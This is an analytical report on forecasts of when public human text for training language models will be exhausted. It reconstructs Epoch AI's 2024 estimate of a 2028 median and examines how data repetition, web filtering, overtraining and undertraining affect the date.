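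In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. They estimated R* at about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive models, and found that for diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 epochs.

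Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, saw the same crossover at a larger scale. They trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters for roughly 150 epochs on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, or about 1.5 trillion tokens in total. It overtook an autoregressive model trained under matched settings.

If diffusion models can train on the same text for a hundred epochs and gain nearly as much as from fresh text, exhaustion would come about five years later. But much of their advantage seems to come from comparison with poorly regularized autoregressive models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens. At the standard weight decay, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. With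 strong weight decay for both, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two are about equal. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also attributes most of the benefit to the random hiding of tokens, and reports that autoregressive models can match it with dropout and weight decay. Ni and colleagues had added noise to their autoregressive models without closing the gap, so the question isn't fully settled.

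Diffusion also needs a great deal of compute before it outperforms autoregressive training. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the compute needed to break even grows as the number of unique tokens to the power 2.17. For 100 trillion unique tokens, their formula gives about 5 × 10³² FLOP, which is 10,000 times the compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expect models to use up the stock of human text. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the largest dataset used to fit the formula was a million times smaller than 100 trillion tokens, but it gives no reason to raise the credit for repeated training in a forecast for the next few years.

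### Buying data efficiency with compute

Better training of ordinary models looks more promising. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from a fixed dataset if compute were unlimited. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million to 1.6 billion unique tokens. With the standard recipe, models overfitted when they had too many epochs or parameters. Raising the weight decay to about 30 times the usual value fixed the overfitting, and larger models kept getting better.

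On 200 million tokens, the best single model matched what the standard recipe would have achieved with 2.09 times as much text. An ensemble, which averaged the predictions of five models, raised this to 3.75 times. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models gave 5.17 times. The standard recipe already included repetition with a tuned number of epochs, so these gains add to those from repetition. They would delay the exhaustion of human text by another 0.8 years for the single model and 1.5 years for the ensemble.

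They also report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency from continuing to train Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens and averaged together beat one trained on 73 billion. Little of this gain came from repetition. A smaller batch size raised the average score from 30.6% to 34.5%, repeating the text raised it to 35.8%, and averaging eight models raised it to 40.6%. The 73-billion-token model used the original settings, so the 17.5-fold gain reflects better tuning as well as better use of data, and forecasters should not apply it to the whole stock of human text.

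Two further methods offer smaller or less certain gains. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token from partly hidden text as well as from the full text. In models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this worked better than strong weight decay alone. For datasets of 200 million to 400 million tokens, they estimated that it was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, which would delay the date when text runs out by less than four months. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) covers sparse models, which use only some of their parameters, with up to 1.92 billion parameters, 2.6 billion unique tokens and 16 epochs. Sparse models could repeat text more times before the repeats lost their value, which suggests a somewhat higher R* for such models.

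Whether a forecast should include the gains found by Kim and colleagues depends on how much compute developers will have when the text runs out. Their best single model had seven parameters for every unique token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio. Training at that ratio on 100 trillion unique tokens for the same eight epochs would take about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 60 times the compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expect exhaustion. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would have that much about two and a half years after the text ran out. The gains would therefore do little to postpone the exhaustion date, but they could keep models improving on the same text afterwards.

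## The June 2024 forecast and what moved the date to 2028

By 2024, forecasters had evidence that training on the same text more than once works, and that ordinary web pages can be as good for training as books and papers. Villalobos and colleagues used both findings when they rebuilt their forecast that June. Their median estimate of when public human text would run out was 2028, four years later than the date they had forecast in 2022 for high-quality text.

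Villalobos and colleagues now estimated a single effective stock instead of separate high- and low-quality stocks, and they started from the text on the indexed web. *Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the version published at a machine learning conference that July, gives the same range of dates.

### Counting the indexed web

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of the indexed web, the pages that search engines list, from the number of results Google reports for individual words. If a word appears on 1% of the pages in a representative sample, and Google reports a billion results for it, the index should contain about 100 billion pages. They repeated this with 100 words, ranging from common to rare, and took the word frequencies from a large set of cleaned web pages.

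The June 2024 forecast's median estimate for the indexed web was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Those pages were estimated to hold about 510 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 2,000 tokens a page. The 2022 paper's estimate for websites in search indexes was 221 trillion words, or about 276 trillion tokens, so the estimate nearly doubled.

Changing either of two assumptions behind the page count could move the exhaustion date by just under a year. Google reports about twice as many results through its programming interface, which Villalobos and colleagues used, as it shows on its website. With the website's numbers, the stock would be half as large and exhaustion would come 0.8 years earlier. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one observatory of languages online puts the English share of web content at about 20%. If the lower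 share is right, the web could be up to 2.25 times as large as estimated, which would delay exhaustion by 0.9 years.

### How much web text is good enough

Because the 2022 forecast used a fixed recipe, the supply of curated sources, such as books and papers, limited the size of the whole dataset. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) built a dataset from Common Crawl alone to test whether developers needed curated sources at all.

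Their software first blocked fraudulent and adult websites, extracted the main text of each page and kept only English pages. This left 48% of the documents. It then removed machine-generated spam, pages that repeated themselves, and stray lines such as navigation buttons and counts of likes, which left 23%. Finally, it removed near-copies of other pages and long passages that appeared elsewhere, which cut the dataset roughly in half again. The resulting dataset, RefinedWeb, had about five trillion tokens. The software also blocked Wikipedia and other common sources of curated text, so these could not have improved the results.

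Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion parameters on RefinedWeb and tested them on 18 language tasks without showing them any examples. The models did significantly better than publicly available models trained with the same compute on The Pile, one of the curated datasets on which the 2022 forecast had relied. They also matched GPT-3 models trained with similar compute.

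These were small models, but the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, where several of the researchers worked, trusted the result enough to apply it to larger ones. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), web text made up 84% of the institute's 3.5-trillion-token training dataset.

If web text is good enough, forecasters must also estimate how much of it to keep. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) started with 7.6 billion tokens from Common Crawl that had already passed ordinary filters. They scored each passage by its perplexity, which measures how badly a separate language model predicts it, and discarded the passages with the highest and lowest scores. Very predictable text was poor training material. A model with 124 million parameters did best when trained on the half of the passages with middling scores. Its perplexity on new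 text was 0.97% lower than that of a model trained on everything. Keeping only the middle 30% still gave a 0.80% improvement.

Marion and colleagues trained each 124-million-parameter model on 33 billion tokens, so the model with the full dataset trained for 4.4 epochs and the one with the filtered 30% trained for about 14.5. By the repetition formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, the smaller dataset was equivalent to about a quarter less fresh text, yet it produced the better model. Filtering therefore more than made up for the extra repetition, at least for a very small model.

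Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text without losing much performance. Both experiments fit this range. RefinedWeb's filtering and deduplication kept about a quarter of the English text. If ordinary filters keep half of the text, and 30–50% of what they keep is enough, as it was for Marion and colleagues, then 15–25% of the original remains.

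Neither experiment shows that the other 60–90% is worthless, though. Marion and colleagues lost nothing by discarding text because they had a fixed amount of compute and could use it to repeat better text. A developer with plenty of compute and no unused good text might prefer mediocre pages to a tenth pass over the good ones. Using those pages would add at most 1.8 years to the forecast, if all 510 trillion tokens were as useful as the best 20%. The true gain would be much smaller.

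Villalobos and colleagues also doubted that better data selection could delay exhaustion much further. They noted that pruning helped less in the experiments by Marion and colleagues than tripling the dataset would have, and that another study found a benefit equivalent to only 20% more text. An extra 20% delays exhaustion by about two and a half months. Filtering matters in their forecast mainly because it lets them count web text as good text, which affects the forecast much more than any improvement in the filters would.

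### From 510 trillion tokens to 300 trillion

The last adjustment is for training on the same text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues capped the value of this repetition at five times the unique text, and their summary gives a range of two to five. In the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, repeats can add as much as 15 times the unique text, but only after dozens of epochs, so the cap is sensible.

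The table multiplies the three inputs, in trillions of tokens. The middle column uses geometric means, which suit quantities that are uncertain by a factor rather than by a fixed amount.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 510 | 510 | 510 |
| Share good enough for training | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Usable text | 51 | 102 | 204 |
| Credit for repetition | 2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times |
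| Effective stock | 102 | 323 | 1,020 |

The middle column comes close to the published 300 trillion tokens. It also shows that the forecast assumes developers would have about 100 trillion distinct tokens for the largest training runs and would train on them several times. They would have trained on all the good text once by about 1.3 years before the exhaustion date.

The low and high columns happen to match the published 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, even though they leave out the uncertainty about the size of the web. Including it gives nearly the same interval, because all three inputs are unlikely to be at their low or high ends at once. If the ranges for quality and repetition are 95% intervals and all three inputs are independent, the 90% interval for the effective stock runs from about 90 trillion to 1,100 trillion. The number of pages accounts for about 70% of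 the variance (on a logarithmic scale), and repetition for less than 10%. A reliable count of web pages would therefore narrow the forecast much more than better experiments on repetition.

The caption of the paper's main figure gives the effective stock as about 400 trillion tokens, not 300 trillion. The growth of the web may explain the difference. A stock of 300 trillion in 2024 would reach 400 trillion in 2028 if it grew by 7.5% a year, which is within the 0–10% range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. Their compute figure for the exhaustion date, 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, also fits the larger stock, since compute-optimal training takes 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 400 trillion tokens and 2.7 × 10²⁸ for 300 trillion. Using 400 trillion instead of 300 trillion moves the exhaustion date by only four months.

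There is a bigger discrepancy between the forecast's estimate of usable text and an estimate based on RefinedWeb. RefinedWeb's five trillion tokens of English text came from Common Crawl, which has about 75 billion distinct addresses. Google's index has an estimated 250 billion pages, and 55% of pages aren't in English. Scaling RefinedWeb up to account for both gives about 37 trillion tokens, compared with the forecast's 102 trillion.

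Most of the gap seems to come from page length. Villalobos and colleagues sampled 1,000 pages from RefinedWeb and found an average of about 640 tokens, less than a third of the 2,000 that their own totals imply. RefinedWeb keeps only the main text, without menus and advertisements. If 37 trillion is the better figure for usable text, the effective stock is about 120 trillion tokens and exhaustion comes a little over a year earlier. RefinedWeb may be too strict a standard, since its developers reported removing far more duplicates than others had. Still, the comparison suggests the true stock is more likely to be below 300 trillion than above it.

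### The demand for text and the median date

Villalobos and colleagues again projected dataset size in two ways, one based on historical growth and the other on compute. The historical projection extends growth of 2.4-fold a year without accounting for whether developers will have the compute to train on so much text. The compute-based projection uses a compute forecast. Epoch AI published an early version of that forecast in 2022, based on more than a hundred milestone models going back to 1952.

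The two projections agree closely in the late 2020s. Llama 3 had 15 trillion training tokens in April 2024, and at 2.4-fold growth a year, datasets would reach 300 trillion in late 2027. The compute projection can start from GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's database. With fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would have enough compute for 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027 and reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the start of 2028.

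The final forecast gives the two projections equal weight. A date that is plausible under either one remains plausible in the mixture, and agreement between them doesn't make the forecast more certain. This is reasonable because the projections are not independent. Developers chose the datasets in the historical record partly according to the compute they had, so a slowdown in compute would make both projections too fast.

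In their summary, Villalobos and colleagues give an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 around the median of 2028. These dates are for compute-optimal training, and overtraining would make them earlier.

### What moved the date by four years

In the same summary, Villalobos and colleagues explain why the date moved from 2024 to 2028. Filtered web text made their estimate of the high-quality stock five times larger, and repetition increased it by a further two to five times. At the 2024 growth rate, the fivefold increase delays exhaustion by 1.8 years, and repetition delays it by another 0.8 to 1.8 years. The combined delay of 2.6 to 3.7 years seems to explain nearly all of the move.

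The explanation leaves out the demand for text, although Villalobos and colleagues also raised the assumed growth of datasets from 1.7-fold to 2.4-fold a year. The earlier rate was based on language models going back to 1990, and the later one on models since 2010, when datasets grew faster. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens would take about 5.7 years to reach 300 trillion at the old rate and 3.4 years at the new one. (These durations are calculated from the growth rates and don't appear in the paper.) If Villalobos and colleagues had kept the old rate, the larger stock would have lasted until about 2030.

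The compute projection also became faster, and now reaches 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 instead of about 2030.

The next table uses the historical projection and changes one input at a time. The shifts in the date are approximate because they are reconstructed from the published inputs, and they are not Epoch AI's own figures. Like the earlier reconstruction of the 2022 dates, the table starts from the largest dataset of September 2021, which had about 2 trillion words, or 2.5 trillion tokens.

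| Input changed | Exhaustion date | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None: a stock of 11 trillion tokens, with datasets growing 1.7-fold a year | mid-2024 | |
| Usable text rises to 102 trillion tokens | late 2028 | 4.2 years later |
| Credit for repetition raises the effective stock to 300 trillion | late 2030 | 2.0 years later |
| Largest dataset is now Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, in April 2024 | end of 2029 | 0.8 years earlier |
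| Datasets grow 2.4-fold a year | late 2027 | 2.3 years earlier |

The larger stock would have delayed exhaustion by more than six years if nothing else had changed. Higher demand cancelled about half of that delay. Part of the increase had already happened, because Llama 3's dataset was larger than the 2022 trend predicted, and the rest comes from an assumption about future growth. The reconstruction puts exhaustion a few months before the published median, and allowing the stock to grow closes most of that gap.

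The order of the changes affects the size of each shift but not the net result. If the 2024 growth rate is applied first, the additional web text moves the date by 2.5 years instead of 4.2, and repetition moves it by 1.2 years instead of 2.0.

Web text also contributes more in the table than the fivefold increase in Epoch AI's explanation, since 102 trillion tokens of usable text is nine times the 2022 stock. A fivefold increase would match the bottom of the quality range, where only 10% of the web is good enough, and is closer to the estimate from scaling up RefinedWeb. The summary doesn't show how Villalobos and colleagues arrived at five, so the individual contributions are less certain than the overall move.

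The 2024 model's stock of usable text is about nine times the 2022 paper's high-quality stock and a ninth of its low-quality stock, which was 741 trillion words, or about 930 trillion tokens. Allowing for repeated training on the same text raises the effective stock to about a third of the low-quality stock. One caveat in the 2022 paper was that developers might find good text within the low-quality stock, and RefinedWeb confirmed this within eight months of that paper.

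Synthetic data played no part in the four-year move. The larger stock consists entirely of human text, some of it counted more than once, and the demand projections don't assume that model-written text will replace any of it. The paper discusses synthetic data as a way to continue after human text runs out.

### Private messages and closed platforms

Villalobos and colleagues tested how much the date would change if developers could also use text that search engines can't index. Much of it is on social media platforms that show most of their content only to users who log in. The researchers estimated the amount of text on several large platforms, then divided each figure by the platform's share of web traffic to estimate the total for this hidden part of the web.

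| Platform | Text on the platform, trillions of tokens | Share of web traffic | Implied total, trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 3.6% | 3,000 |
| Instagram | 8 | 1.5% | 580 |
| Twitter | 17 | 1.3% | 1,370 |
| Reddit | 0.6 | 0.44% | 140 |

The geometric mean is 760 trillion tokens, somewhat more than the indexed web. The method assumes that text is distributed in the same way as traffic, which is clearly wrong for a site like Instagram, where people mostly look at pictures. The highest estimate is about 20 times the lowest, and Villalobos and colleagues expected the figures to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. (Reddit is public, and they included it as a check.)

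Private messages are a similarly large source. Meta's messaging apps handled about 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues used a sample of WhatsApp messages to estimate 4.5 tokens per message. That comes to 165 trillion tokens a year and more than 1,000 trillion in total. Emails might add another 625 trillion a year, if a tenth of them are unique and those average 50 words.

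Some of these calculations contain errors. The average WhatsApp message in the sample had 5.66 words, or about 7 tokens at 0.8 words per token, so the annual total should be closer to 260 trillion. For Reddit, the paper reports 75 billion tokens a year, but its counts of daily posts and comments come to about 5 billion. Using the lower figure would roughly halve the estimate for closed platforms. The two errors push in opposite directions, and both are small compared with the uncertainty in the method.

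Adding closed platforms and private messages is estimated to delay the date by about a year and a half if private text is as useful as public text. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that it is, since social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages. Training on private messages would also violate the privacy of people who never expected it, and would probably lead to lawsuits.

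Another problem is that competing companies own the text, so no single training run could include all of it, and an exhaustion date depends on the largest dataset that one developer can assemble. This objection is weaker for messages than for social media posts, because the estimate for messages comes entirely from Meta's apps, and Meta trains its own models. For other developers, the delay would be much shorter than a year and a half.

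### Images, video and new web pages

Pictures and video are easier to collect than private messages. Villalobos and colleagues valued an image, or a second of video, at about 30 tokens of text. On that basis, ten years of photographs are worth a few hundred trillion tokens, and all online video might be worth about 1,000 trillion. The video figure could be too low, because one trillion seconds uploaded to YouTube each year for ten years, at 30 tokens a second, comes to 300 trillion tokens, whereas the paper gives 100 trillion for YouTube before scaling up to other sites. But 30 tokens a second is generous if most of what a language model can learn from a video is in the speech, which amounts to only four or five tokens a second.

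In August 2024, Epoch AI included these sources in a broader estimate of the data available by 2030. It judged that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the supply. After allowing for uncertainty about quality, repetition and how efficiently models process images and sound, it estimated the total at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. The top of that range is 67 times the 300 trillion in the June forecast and would delay exhaustion by 4.8 years, while the bottom would delay it by four months.

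The web will also keep growing before 2028, but Villalobos and colleagues found that this makes little difference to the date. For the web as a whole, they modelled growth from the number of people online:

S(y) = k ∫ H(x) σ(0.15(x − 2016)) dx

S(y) is the stock in year y, and H(x) is the world population in year x. The function σ is an S-shaped curve for the share of people online, which passes 50% in 2016. The integral runs from 1950 to year y, and k is the amount of text each person online produces per year. The model therefore assumes people write at a constant rate, and that the stock grows only because more of them are online for longer. To test its shape, Villalobos and colleagues fitted the curve to the number of posts on Reddit, where it matched the slowdown in growth better than a plain exponential did.

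The formula implies that the stock grew by about 8% in 2024 and will grow by 5–6% a year in the mid-2030s. Epoch AI estimated in August that the indexed web would grow by 50% by 2030, or about 7% a year. Training datasets are growing much faster than any of these rates. If the stock grew by 10% a year instead of staying constant, datasets would take 3.8 years instead of 3.4 to grow from 15 trillion tokens to the effective stock.

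Human text may be growing even more slowly, because models now write some of the new pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 web pages in July 2026, and one in ten showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Removing a tenth of the stock would bring exhaustion forward by only about six weeks. But for a web that grows by 5% a year, a tenth of all pages equals about two years of growth.

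## How overtraining and undertraining change the picture

The 2028 median assumes that developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Many already train on far more, which uses up text faster. Once text is scarce, they may train on fewer.

### Why developers overtrain

A developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model half the size costs half as much to run. Training on more text can make up for the smaller size.

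Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, which is nearly 11 times the Chinchilla ratio. By the refitted formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*, an equally good compute-optimal model would have about 175 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens. It would have taken 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train instead of 6.3 × 10²⁴, but it would need 2.5 times as much compute per token to run. The smaller model therefore makes up for its extra training compute after about 12.5 trillion tokens of use. At OpenAI's reported 2024 output of 100 billion words a day, that would take 100 days.

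Llama 3 8B, trained on the same text, is a more extreme case, at 94 times the Chinchilla ratio. It took 5.5 times as much compute to train as an equally good compute-optimal model and takes about a quarter as much to run.

### The profit model

How much overtraining pays depends on how customers respond to quality and price. In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer who chooses a model size N, a dataset size D and a price P per token to maximise

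profit = I(P − 2N) − 6ND

I is the number of tokens that customers buy. Each brings in P and costs 2N to generate, and 6ND is the cost of training. (Prices are in units of compute, so that they can be compared with costs.) Training and running the model together use up a fixed budget, C₀ = 6ND + 2NI. Demand follows

I = I₀ · L^(−r) · P^(−h)

where I₀ sets the size of the market and L is the reducible loss, the part of the model's error that more parameters or more text could remove. The parameter r is the sensitivity of demand to quality: if L falls by 1%, customers buy about r% more tokens. The parameter h is the sensitivity to price: if the price rises by 1%, they buy about h% fewer.

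Villalobos and colleagues considered values of h above 1, for which a price cut raises revenue. They argued that r should be at least about 7, because otherwise demand would grow more slowly than the training compute needed to improve the model. They then solved their model for three pairs of h and r.

Total costs always equal C₀, so the developer only has to maximise revenue, I × P. Replacing P using the demand equation makes this equivalent to maximising I^(h−1) / L^r. The best degree of overtraining therefore depends only on the ratio (h − 1)/r, which is the importance of selling more tokens relative to selling better ones.

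| r | h | Overtraining reported in the paper | Overtraining calculated from the printed equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | very little | 1.3 times |
| 7 | 2 | about 5 times | 11 times |
| 10 | 2.4 | about 100 times at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10.5 times |

The paper's third result doesn't follow from its equations. The last two rows have almost the same ratio, 0.143 and 0.14, so they should give almost the same answer. Hundredfold overtraining with r = 10 would require an h of about 3.4. The published curves may rely on assumptions that the paper doesn't list. Either way, the model is better evidence for roughly five- to tenfold overtraining than for hundredfold overtraining. Llama 3 8B is stronger evidence for hundredfold overtraining than the model is.

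The model also assumes text is free, so it can't show developers overtraining less as text runs short. That assumption was reasonable in 2024, when compute was scarcer than data.

### What overtraining does to the date

Overtraining by a factor of f means training on 20f tokens per parameter, so the formula for dataset size becomes

D = √(20fC/6)

With the same compute, the developer needs √f times as much text. Fivefold overtraining takes 2.2 times as much, and hundredfold takes ten times as much. At the usual growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, these shifts follow:

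| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Text needed with the same compute | Change in exhaustion date | Date given by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1 | none | 2028 |
| 5 times | 100 | 2.2 times | 0.9 years earlier | 2027 |
| 10 times (like Llama 3 70B) | 200 | 3.2 times | 1.3 years earlier | not given |
| 100 times (like Llama 3 8B) | 2,000 | 10 times | 2.6 years earlier | 2025 |

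Villalobos and colleagues considered fivefold overtraining a reasonable choice and estimated that it would use up the stock at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. They applied it only to the compute-based projection, starting in 2025. The historical projection already includes some overtraining.

Villalobos and colleagues kept compute-optimal training in their main estimate for two reasons. They were mainly interested in the most capable models, and compute-optimal training produces the best model for a given budget. They also observed that developers normally reserve heavy overtraining for their smaller models, because overtraining a model near the frontier costs too much.

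Meta's next release, Llama 3.1 405B, supported the second reason. It came out a month after the forecast and was trained on 38.5 tokens per parameter, just under twice the Chinchilla ratio.

The first reason is weaker because exhaustion depends on the largest dataset, which doesn't have to belong to the best model. According to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, which collects figures from developers' reports, Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and the much larger Llama 4 Maverick on about 22 trillion. Compute-optimal training may also not give the best results for a given budget if users run a model many times on the same problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) accounts for the compute used by these repeated attempts and their benefit, and finds that they make it better to train smaller models on more text.

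The ratio of 20 is also somewhat uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* found that its fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. A ratio of 4 would delay exhaustion by 0.9 years, while a ratio of 40 would bring it forward by less than half that.

### Tokens per parameter in current models

Overtraining has become more common since the forecast. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in models with downloadable weights had grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022. Recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

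The word "active" matters because most large open models are now mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its active parameters are the ones that process each token, and they determine how much compute it takes to train and run the model. The total number of parameters can be ten or thirty times as large.

The table shows both ratios. The figures for the first four models come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, and those for Qwen3 and GLM-5 come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*. The rest come from the developers' reports: *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

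| Model | Training tokens, trillions | Active parameters, billions | Total parameters, billions | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 15 | 70 | 70 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 | 405 | 405 | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 | 37 | 671 | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 | 32 | 1,000 | 484 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 36 | 22 | 235 | 1,640 | 153 |
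| GLM-5 | 28.5 | 40 | 744 | 713 | 38 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 | 55 | 550 | 364 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 49 | 1,600 | 673 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 | 13 | 284 | 2,460 | 113 |
| A.X K2 | 8.2 | 33 | 688 | 248 | 12 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is overtrained by a factor of 34 if we count only its active parameters, but it is almost exactly at the Chinchilla ratio if we count all of them. Neither comparison is quite fair, because Hoffmann and colleagues derived the ratio from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

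Researchers have since fitted scaling laws for mixtures of experts. One, used in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), implies that the best ratio for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 55 tokens per active parameter. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, the best ratio rose with the number of experts at every compute budget. Total parameters also matter, since *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked at around 20 tokens per total parameter.

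Some apparent overtraining is therefore compute-optimal for mixture-of-experts models. Relative to their optimum of 55 tokens per active parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is overtrained by a factor of about 12. But even compute-optimal mixture-of-experts models need more text than the 2024 forecast assumed. At 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the scaling law gives about 620 trillion tokens instead of 410 trillion, which would make human text run out about half a year sooner.

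The largest training runs would need most of the stock if they used the ratios in the table. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio, a mixture of experts trained with as much compute as Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate) would need about 240 trillion tokens, equal to four fifths of the effective stock of human text. These figures don't show that any developer has done this, because the models in the table used much less compute and their ratios count every token read in training, including repeated and synthetic ones.

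Developers also still have reason to keep active parameters low. The base model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) activates at most 16 billion parameters, a third as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and performs about as well. DeepSeek attributes much of the improvement to better training data, so a small model doesn't always need a larger dataset.

### What happens after the text runs out

Overtraining moves the exhaustion date. Undertraining, as Villalobos and colleagues model it, leaves the date alone and postpones its consequences: developers have already used all the text, and they spend further compute on bigger models. (If developers started undertraining earlier, the date would move too.)

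A developer who reaches the limit early because of overtraining can also continue easily, by training a larger model on the same text. With fivefold overtraining, the first fivefold increase in compute after exhaustion brings the model back to the compute-optimal ratio. That takes about a year, so a developer who ran out of text in 2027 would have the same model in 2028 that compute-optimal training would have produced. With hundredfold overtraining, the return takes almost three years. An early date caused by overtraining is therefore much less alarming than one caused by a smaller stock of text.

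To find out how far undertraining could go, Villalobos and colleagues held the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and increased only the number of parameters. They used the reducible part of the Chinchilla formula:

L = A·N^(−a) + B·D^(−b)

The refitted constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* are A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and b = 0.3658. With 300 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.0106. A compute-optimal model for that dataset has 15 trillion parameters, which makes the first term 0.0126 and the total 0.0232. Enlarging the model shrinks only the first term, so L can't fall below 0.0106 with this dataset.

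To express this floor as an amount of compute, suppose that text were unlimited and developers could keep to 20 tokens per parameter. If compute grew k-fold, parameters and tokens would each grow by √k, and L would reach 0.0106 when

0.0126·k^(−a/2) + 0.0106·k^(−b/2) = 0.0106

The solution is k ≈ 83, so even an infinitely large model trained on 300 trillion tokens would only match a compute-optimal model with 83 times the compute. This is 1.9 orders of magnitude, consistent with the paper's "up to 2".

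| Training compute, compared with the start | Parameters, trillions | L | Equivalent compute-optimal scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.0232 | 1 |
| 10 times | 150 | 0.0162 | 7 times |
| 100 times | 1,500 | 0.0131 | 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 15,000 | 0.0117 | 46 times |
| No limit | no limit | 0.0106 | 83 times |

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that undertraining would take two to three orders of magnitude more compute and sustain slowing progress for three to six years. Judging by the table, that extra compute would give developers only about 1.4 to 1.7 orders of magnitude of equivalent scaling.

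If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, undertraining barely slows progress at first. The first year of undertraining improves models as much as a 4.5-fold increase in compute would under compute-optimal training. The equivalent increase falls to 2.9-fold in the second year, 2.1-fold in the third and 1.6-fold in the fourth. At fivefold growth a year, compute increases a thousandfold in a little over four years. That would take six years if compute grew only 3.2-fold a year, which is plausible because the paper's compute projection slows after about 2030.

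### How reliable the undertraining estimate is

The estimate extrapolates the formula far beyond the experiments it is based on. The largest models in those experiments had about 16 billion parameters, and the largest datasets had 500 billion tokens. The calculation starts with a model and a dataset that are each several hundred times larger.

The ratio of tokens to parameters is a more serious problem. *Chinchilla Scaling* left five runs out of its main fit because the formula could not match them. These runs had the fewest tokens per parameter in the data, under 0.4, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute, for unknown reasons. Models undertrained on 300 trillion tokens would reach the same ratio after compute grew fiftyfold, which would take about two and a half years at fivefold growth per year.

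The floor also depends heavily on which constants one uses:

- Hoffmann and colleagues' original values make it equivalent to only about 12 times more compute-optimal training.
- The refitted values make it 83 times.
- Adding the five excluded runs to the fit raises it to nearly 5,000 times, although the uncertainty in B is then five times as large as B itself.

The paper's estimate of up to two orders of magnitude could therefore easily be several times too high or too low. Other formulas don't yet solve this problem. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a new one on several sets of training runs. In one comparison, the Chinchilla formula's errors were about three times as large for predictions furthest outside the fitted range as for those within it. The new formula roughly halved the errors within the range but was hardly better for the furthest predictions.

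The estimate of 300 trillion tokens looks optimistic because it includes an allowance for repeated training that should shrink as models grow. Chai and Xiong found that larger models can make use of fewer epochs. Mixtures of experts might benefit even less from repetition. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that they overfit more to repeated text, although *When Data Is Scarce* suggested that sparse models tolerate repetition better.

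Kim and colleagues tested undertraining directly, though on only 200 million tokens. With weight decay strong enough to prevent overfitting, the loss followed

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

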